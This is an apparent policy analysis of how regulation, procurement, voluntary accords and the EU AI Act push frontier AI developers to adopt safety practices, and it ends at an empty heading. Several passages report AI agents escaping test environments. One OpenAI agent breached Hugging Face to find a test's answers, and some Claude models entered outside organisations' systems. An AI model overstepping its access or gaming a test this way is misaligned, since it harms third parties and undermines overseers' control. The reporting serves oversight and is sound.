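# External levers that compel frontier AI developers to adopt safety practices

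## What it takes to make a safety practice non-optional

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Several US laws set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 computing operations in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses performance instead, and includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. Either definition covers only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

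A safety practice is a concrete step that lowers the risk of serious harm from a frontier AI model. Before release, a developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It can protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from theft, and monitor models in use for signs that they are pursuing goals nobody gave them. It can also write a safety framework, which is a plan for identifying and limiting severe risks, and let outside auditors check whether staff follow it. Several leading developers already do some of this voluntarily, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large panel of scientists, finds limited evidence on how well the common measures work over the long run.

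A safety practice has no effect at a company that does not use it. Seven external levers might lead developers to adopt a practice by changing what they gain or lose from doing so: regulation, transparency mandates, liability, insurance requirements, government procurement, investors, and business customers. The important question is which of these levers bind every frontier developer, not just the companies that were already willing to adopt the practice.

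### Why a company leaves a known practice unused

The most obvious reason is cost. Tests for dangerous capabilities require skilled staff and computing power, and they delay a finished model's release by weeks, during which it earns nothing. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* describes a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. In such a market, some customers who would have bought a delayed model buy a rival's instead.

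Much of the harm that safety practices prevent would also fall on people who neither make the model nor pay for it. Economists call this an externality: the price doesn't reflect the damage, so the seller has too little reason to avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without consent, which harm the people depicted, and adds that incentives weaken when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A catastrophe would be the extreme case. If criminals used a stolen model to shut down a hospital network, the developer would lose some sales and perhaps some lawsuits, but the patients would suffer much greater harm.

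Customers push developers towards some kinds of safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes frequent small failures from rare large ones. A chatbot that invents facts annoys paying users, so a company that fixes the problem gains sales. OpenAI's decision to abandon a model called GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern, since the company said it did so because the model frequently ignored instructions. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no comparable reward, because buyers do not notice a disaster that doesn't happen. Trout adds that start-ups burning through cash fear falling behind more than they fear an unlikely accident, and that safety research costs its funder up front while rivals share the benefits. Trout cites press reports from 2024 and 2025 that leading developers rushed their dangerous-capability tests or ran them only after release. The argument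 rests on ordinary economics, though this evidence is anecdotal and Trout works for an AI insurance company.

Rivalry makes the problem worse by adding an incentive to race that is easy to confuse with the externality. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of the race between developers, splits the incentive to race into discounting (profit now is worth more than profit later), harm to others, and the contest itself, in which the first to arrive takes a prize. A law that makes a developer pay for harm to others leaves the contest unchanged. Only a lever that also holds back the developer's rivals would reduce the pressure from the contest.

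*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examined the contest with human players, who chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. Players who lagged chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their decisions. A laboratory game is weak evidence about a company's board, but developers have voiced the worry it supports. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the global industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

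Competition does not always lead developers to neglect safety, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome. Developers also sometimes choose to accept real delays. OpenAI partly suspended training of its most advanced tools after one of its agents reached the internet without authorization on September 20, 2026. If the players in the experiment are any guide, a company that felt it was falling behind would find that decision harder.

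### Comply, defy or leave

Suppose a lever requires some practice. A developer can comply, at a cost C that includes delay as well as money. It can defy the requirement, at an expected cost of pS + R, where p is the chance that someone catches and punishes it, S is the penalty, and R is the revenue, capital or insurance cover that it loses by refusing. Or it can leave the market or the jurisdiction, at a cost E. The lever makes the practice non-optional for that developer only when C is the smallest of the three:

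C < pS + R and C < E

R is not multiplied by p because a customer or insurer who asks for an audit report up front withholds business from any developer that cannot produce one, whereas a regulator has to discover a violation before it can fine anyone. C is a net cost, so if testing also spares the developer an embarrassing recall, that saving is subtracted. If C is negative, the developer needs no lever to adopt the practice.

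In this example with invented numbers, a rule requires six weeks of testing by an outside team before each release. The tests cost $40 million and the developer loses $260 million in sales to rivals because of the delay, so C is $300 million. Leaving the jurisdiction would cost $2 billion, and the regulator catches half of all violations.

| Invented case (millions of dollars) | Comply: C | Defy: pS + R | Leave: E | Cheapest choice |
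|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 10 | 300 | 5 | 2,000 | Defy |
| Fine of 1,000 | 300 | 500 | 2,000 | Comply |
| Fine of 10, and customers withhold 400 from untested models | 300 | 405 | 2,000 | Comply |
| Fine of 1,000, developer has few local sales | 300 | 500 | 50 | Leave |
| Fine of 300, and the rule binds rivals too | 100 | 150 | 2,000 | Comply |

If the fine is 10 million, a developer saves money by paying it and skipping the tests. The same rule can still be effective if customers insist on testing, because a developer that skips the tests also loses their business. A developer with few local sales will leave the market rather than comply, even if the fine is a hundred times larger.

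If the rule also makes competitors wait six weeks, fewer buyers switch to them during the delay. The lost sales might fall from 260 million dollars to, say, 60 million, which lowers C from 300 million to 100 million. A 300 million dollar fine with an even chance of being imposed has an expected cost of 150 million, which is enough to exceed the new C but not the original. So a lever that covers every company can work with smaller penalties than one that singles out a few.

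Real decisions are more complicated than this. Managers can only guess at p. Founders may care about things other than money, and a developer that dislikes a rule can lobby to change it. A penalty larger than everything a company owns deters no more than losing the company would, which is a particular problem for liability. None of the three costs includes harm to outsiders unless a lever adds it, so the developer's cheapest choice can still be very bad for everyone else.

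### Reach, force, and what they leave open

In this model, a lever's reach is the set of developers it acts on, whether or not they want it to. Its force is how much a developer within reach loses by refusing, or pS + R. A large customer can have great force over one supplier but no reach beyond it. A law can reach every developer in a country but have little force because the fine is too small to matter to any of them.

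Whether a lever makes AI safer also depends on how specific the required practice is. A requirement to "manage severe risks responsibly" may carry the same fine as one to "let an outside team test for these listed capabilities for six weeks", but the vague version lets each developer choose the cheapest interpretation. C then falls to the cost of some paperwork, and everyone complies without doing much. Critics of insurance as a form of regulation make this complaint about insurers, who by Trout's account have sometimes encouraged box-checking that helps a client avoid liability. Specific requirements have a drawback too, because a detailed test that suits this year's models may miss what next year's can do.

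Someone also has to verify that the developer did what was required, and the quality of that check largely determines p. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", and that publishing more information is not enough, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They define four levels of assurance for an outside audit, ranging from lower levels where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides to a highest level where the auditor can rule out deception on any matter of substance.

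The lowest level of audit is the best that current practice achieves, and the top two are not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. Several of the people who reached this conclusion work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more auditing, but it is unflattering to their own field. Even a determined regulator cannot yet order an audit that would reliably expose a developer determined to hide something. Secrecy also intensifies the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a two-company model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

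### Great force behind the wrong demand

The US government used a very strong lever against a safety practice in the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but in contract negotiations Anthropic kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that military contractors, suppliers and partners had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. The contract itself was worth up to $200 million, but TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*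 reports that Anthropic warned it could lose billions.

In the model's terms, R was many times the value of the contract, because the designation also cut into Anthropic's business with other companies. The demand was specific, and anyone could check compliance by reading the contract, but it required a developer to drop two limits on dangerous uses. The Pentagon argued that private vendors should not dictate how the armed forces operate. Even if that argument is persuasive, the pressure worked against safety. Anthropic still refused. Evidently the company considered giving up those limits worse than a loss it estimated in the billions, so C depends on the developer's own judgment.

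Courts have split on whether the government may use this lever. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her finding that there was no articulable basis to believe Anthropic would sabotage its model. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. The majority held that the question depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge said the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according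 to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and on November 20 Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court was likely to agree. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors that rely on Claude run a legal risk until Anthropic wins.

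### Four kinds of developer

Whether a lever binds a company can depend on what the company sells, who controls it and where it is based. Four kinds of developer account for most of this variation.

US labs that sell widely have the most to lose from an unhappy regulator or customer. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Moran puts its revenue for the first nine months of the year at $33.2 billion. OpenAI is still private. Its latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, and Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars pour une valorisation de 1 250 milliards* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and revenue split equally between consumers and businesses. Google develops its Gemini models inside a listed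 group with a vast advertising business, so it depends far less than the other two on new investment.

Meta and xAI also sell to the public, but at each of them a founder can outvote all the other shareholders. SpaceX bought xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026, and the business is now called SpaceXAI, according to Expansión's *Elon Musk al estrado* (2026). Elon Musk holds about 85% of SpaceX's votes, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger*. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. Investors who want either company to adopt a safety practice have to persuade its founder, but public authorities do not. The New York City Council, for example, has subpoenaed SpaceXAI over its safety measures and can ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

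Some labs sell little or nothing, so they have few or no customers to lose, though they do have investors. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that the company has raised about 8 billion dollars. It also cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 such research labs, fewer than 35% of which had released a commercial offering. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that SSI plans to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported an investor's claim in August that a first model was days away, and talk that other backers were pressing for a product, but Singh's article from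 late October mentions no product.

Chinese labs are the remaining kind. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, although Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed. These labs don't obviously lack money either. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) notes that DeepSeek was close to a $12 billion funding round in October. An American or European authority can threaten these companies' sales within its borders, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

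## What developers do when governments only ask

The US federal government has so far relied mainly on asking frontier developers to adopt safety practices. Their responses give a baseline for judging the seven levers, since a lever adds something only if it gets a developer to do more than a request would. The two most important requests, both from 2026, are a June executive order about early access to new models and a September accord about controls and audits inside the companies.

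### Early access to new models

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to submit powerful models to the government before release. According to Mondaq, agencies use classified tests to measure a model's hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model then gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Officials can help choose those partners, although the order has no criteria for the choice. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

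The order covers only some of the dangers. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes a policy focused on cybersecurity and national security, with less emphasis on broader AI safety. The order might never cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen.

Industry lobbying weakened the request before Trump signed it. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. The version Trump planned to sign on May 21 called for a voluntary 90-day review. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, each phoned Trump shortly before the ceremony, and he called it off. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies against Chinese competitors. Industry executives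 had wanted a review closer to two weeks. OpenAI had supported the 90-day version, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all welcomed the shorter version.

The order left the details to a framework, which the administration finished by August 3. An official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was finished and that a meeting with industry was set for the next day, but would not describe the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also declined to disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). This secrecy removes one of the few penalties for refusing a voluntary request, because a developer loses no customers by staying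 away if nobody outside knows who takes part.

More is known about a separate testing programme at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar agreements from 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, for risks including hacking and biological and chemical weapons. So a request can lead to real testing at most of the leading American labs. But Meta was not among the five companies, and none of the five had to give CAISI a veto over release.

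### A request with export controls behind it

The labs had reasons to cooperate besides goodwill. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that they saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". The government took such a step on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring US permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic disabled both models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the department lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later, after Anthropic had eased officials' concerns that bad actors could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future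 models.

OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request while those controls were in force. It first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, then launched it generally after the administration approved in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank politically opposes the administration, but OpenAI also said publicly that it was limiting the launch because the government had asked. Mondaq's commercial lawyers had also expected that national security scrutiny and reputational damage could make participation nearly obligatory in practice.

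In the terms of the earlier model, the developer's expected loss from refusing, pS + R, was no longer close to zero, but it was hard to estimate. The controls were a response to one company's safeguards, so they don't show that officials would punish a developer merely for skipping the framework. With a published rule, every developer would know how to avoid a penalty. After June, a developer had to guess what would satisfy the administration, which might depend as much on politics as on safety. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the president could block a model's release without a public standard or court review.

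### The September accord

The second request came from inside the industry. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg had the idea for a safety accord after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and he circulated a draft. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. About a week after the dinner, on September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the lunch but did not sign.

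Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, so the accord asks companies to make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*). It sets out four layers of control, originally without dates. On December 3, the companies and a White House task force agreed on some dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

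| Layer | What the company promises | Dates agreed on December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use | Publish a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
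| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and see that problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force of its own, and National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance, names no auditors and sets no technical standards for what they must test. Each company picks its own auditor. A developer could therefore keep every promise in the table by hiring a friendly firm for a narrow review against standards the developer wrote. The December dates make it easier to see whether a company has done something, but they do little to define how well it must be done.

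A public promise can still create some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* reports the view that it could use this power against a lab that broke its word. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the task force, gave the idea some official backing in October when he said that enforcement against AI wrongdoing would go through the FTC or the Justice Department, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Deception would be easy to prove if a company falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, but much harder if the dispute was over whether its controls were "robust", a word the accord does not define. The White House set up the task force for 120 days from mid-October, so unless someone extends it,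 it will expire about two weeks after the last deadline.

### Whether companies keep such promises

The best evidence comes from eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, using what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

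The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. xAI had not signed the commitments. A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no public proof, so a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence would get the same score as one that broke it. This limitation matters most for the security of model weights, where publishing details could help a thief. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on weight security. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies each scored at most two-thirds, which puts the average for all 16 below 21%.

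Companies did best on the promises that demanded little of them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since describing a model's abilities also advertises it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk the commitments listed, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources. That result is relevant to the 2026 accord, which again asks companies to "empower" an internal team.

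It is also unclear how much of the good behaviour the promises caused. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of the score reflects what willing companies would have done anyway. The study didn't compare the signers with similar companies that never signed, so it can't settle the question.

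Later promises had similar problems. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, to hold back a model whose risks they could not reduce enough. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories. Holding companies to what their frameworks say is harder than checking whether they published them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of the published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and the commitments were often too vague to show whether a company had kept them. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation.

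Promises can also weaken when the government that asked for them changes. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories of the White House commitments whether they would keep them (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which doesn't mean they backed out, but nothing obliged them to answer.

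### The case for asking

Speed is the most obvious advantage of a voluntary accord. Zuckerberg's went from an idea to six signatures in about a week. The accord is also easy to revise because the companies have agreed to keep meeting to update their standards, whereas a law that prescribes particular tests can go out of date before the next model arrives. The Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, adds that companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. But they can also choose a lenient auditor, so the benefit depends heavily on whether outsiders see the auditor's work.

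A voluntary accord can also prepare the way for a law. This one says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Internal controls, independent testing and board oversight are already familiar from banking and other regulated industries, and legislators could learn from several months of practice which parts work. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might eventually treat the accord as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed, although that would take lawsuits.

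Politicians can just as easily treat an accord as a reason not to legislate. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord only "a start", but Sacks treated the job as done, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and the Chinese labs stayed out and are free to ignore the accord, as is any developer founded next year. A signatory that spends heavily on its controls still has to compete with all of them.

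### Why Meta and xAI signed

Meta and xAI signed the accord even though both had held back from the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with a binding European law. One obvious difference is that the European Commission can fine companies for breaking the underlying law, while no one can fine them for breaking the accord. It may also have mattered that Zuckerberg wrote the accord's first draft. And refusing a president in person does a company political damage that declining the EU's code does not.

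Enforcement can't be the whole explanation, because the 90-day review that Musk and Zuckerberg fought in May was also voluntary and had no stated penalties. But the review would have taken time, which they argued they could not spare. The accord calls for a team, an auditor and a committee, none of which has to delay a release. A request for a long delay would probably have lost both companies' support, as the one in May did.

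## Regulation as a condition of selling: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the binding law behind the Code of Practice that Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only in part. The EU can set terms for selling a model in Europe, though it can't tell a company in California how to build one. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains that the rules for general-purpose models apply equally to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A company that never does so can ignore them.

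The lever works because the cost of leaving (E in the earlier model) is large. A developer that leaves the EU gives up a market of about 450 million people. People outside Europe can benefit too, because developers normally train one model for all markets, and any testing or weight protection done to satisfy the EU covers that same model. Safeguards on how people use the model may not spread this way, because a company can switch them on only for European customers.

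### From the threshold to the four duties

The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this class, a tenth of the threshold in several US laws. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The deadline can therefore fall during training, months before release.

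A developer can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the day the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it used less computing power, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Without that authority, a developer that found a more efficient training method could build a highly capable model and avoid these duties.

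The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the four duties that Article 55 of the Act imposes on these developers:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, and record attempts to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise while the company is developing the model.
- Track serious incidents and report them, with possible fixes, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
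- Keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

The relevant risks include biological and chemical weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control over AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That list is much broader than Trump's June executive order, which focuses on hacking. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

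Developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, and Article 55 leaves them considerable discretion over what counts as adequate testing or security.

### Powers over a developer that refuses

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how these powers escalate from asking for documents to taking a model off the market.

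| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it | The documents are insufficient, or the aim is to investigate systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | An order to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
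| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

Under Article 101, the same maximum fine applies to a developer that ignores a request for information or refuses access to its model. This removes one common reason to obstruct a regulator, which is that hiding evidence often carries a smaller penalty than the violation it would reveal.

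For a large company, the maximum fine is far higher than any in the US state laws. Christoph calculates that it would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone is about a billion dollars. But a lab without sales would face a fine of at most €15 million, about 0.2% of what Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised.

The Commission has unusually strong powers to examine models. Article 92 covers access through a programming interface or to source code, and the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also let the Commission ask for the weights and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging so that the company can't see what the evaluators are testing. In urgent cases, it can block a release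 before opening formal proceedings if an infringement appears likely on first examination.

The Act's wording may leave a gap, however. Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and having a representative in Europe, but it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find serious, well-supported grounds for concern. It can still fine a developer for breaching Article 55, and the clause on restricting or withdrawing a model has no such precondition. But a developer's lawyers could use the omission to resist a quick order to improve security, for example.

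### A voluntary code for a compulsory duty

Developers can show that they are meeting these broad duties by following the Code of Practice. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each such model, and in most cases let independent outsiders evaluate the model.

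Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the others, including the one on copyright. Meta signed nothing, saying in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta is therefore the only large US developer that has not signed the part of the code on severe risks.

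Meta still has to do everything that Article 55 requires, but it must devise its own means of compliance and convince the Commission that they are adequate. The same applies to xAI's documentation and copyright policy under Article 53. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told non-signatories to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. In the first year, it treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

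Refusing to sign therefore raises a developer's legal costs without exempting it from the duty. Refusing might still save the company money if it could persuade the Commission to accept a much cheaper alternative. The Commission has not yet published a decision on Meta's alternative, so outsiders cannot tell whether refusing got Meta easier terms.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office spent the first year in "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The European Commission still calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice", and formal powers are for cases where they aren't enough. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, less than four weeks after those powers took effect, according to Mondaq.

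One set of the requests, about safety and security, went to developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described questions about how a lab prevents people or other AI systems from stealing its models, what access it gives outside evaluators, whether it acts on their recommendations, and how it monitors use after release. The other set, about copyright, went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

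Virkkunen said that about ten companies received requests about safety and about twenty received requests about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Those figures fit the total of more than thirty that the Commission confirmed on September 1, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), although Mondaq gives more than thirty for copyright alone. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. She added that the Commission had sent guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model. Some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

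OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced more specific questions about models that had escaped their test environments that summer. In July, an OpenAI agent taking a hacking test exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's answers. Anthropic then searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* recounts. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and made formal requests.

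The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies, and how each developer had changed its risk assessments since. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission received the replies on November 24. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company or found that either broke the law.

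### Testing and internal use

These cases may decide whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. In September, Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reported that legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers extend, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about the October inquiry. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's answer that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

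The Commission may have a safer argument, one that would not require it to show that an escaped test model was itself on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell advanced models in Europe, and Article 55 requires them to assess risks from development as well as from sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A court might still hold that the duty covers only the development of the models a company sells, not of their successors.

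A developer could also finish a model and use it only in-house, for example to speed up its own research. The European Commission's FAQ counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk, citing Recital 97 of the Act. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope.

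This reading is plausible but legally uncertain. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves, and the Commission concedes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The argument is weakest against a lab like SSI, which could train a model far above the threshold and reply that it has no product, no European customers and nothing on any market. Yet someone could steal that model's weights, or the model could escape from a test, just as easily as if it were for sale.

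### Open-weight models

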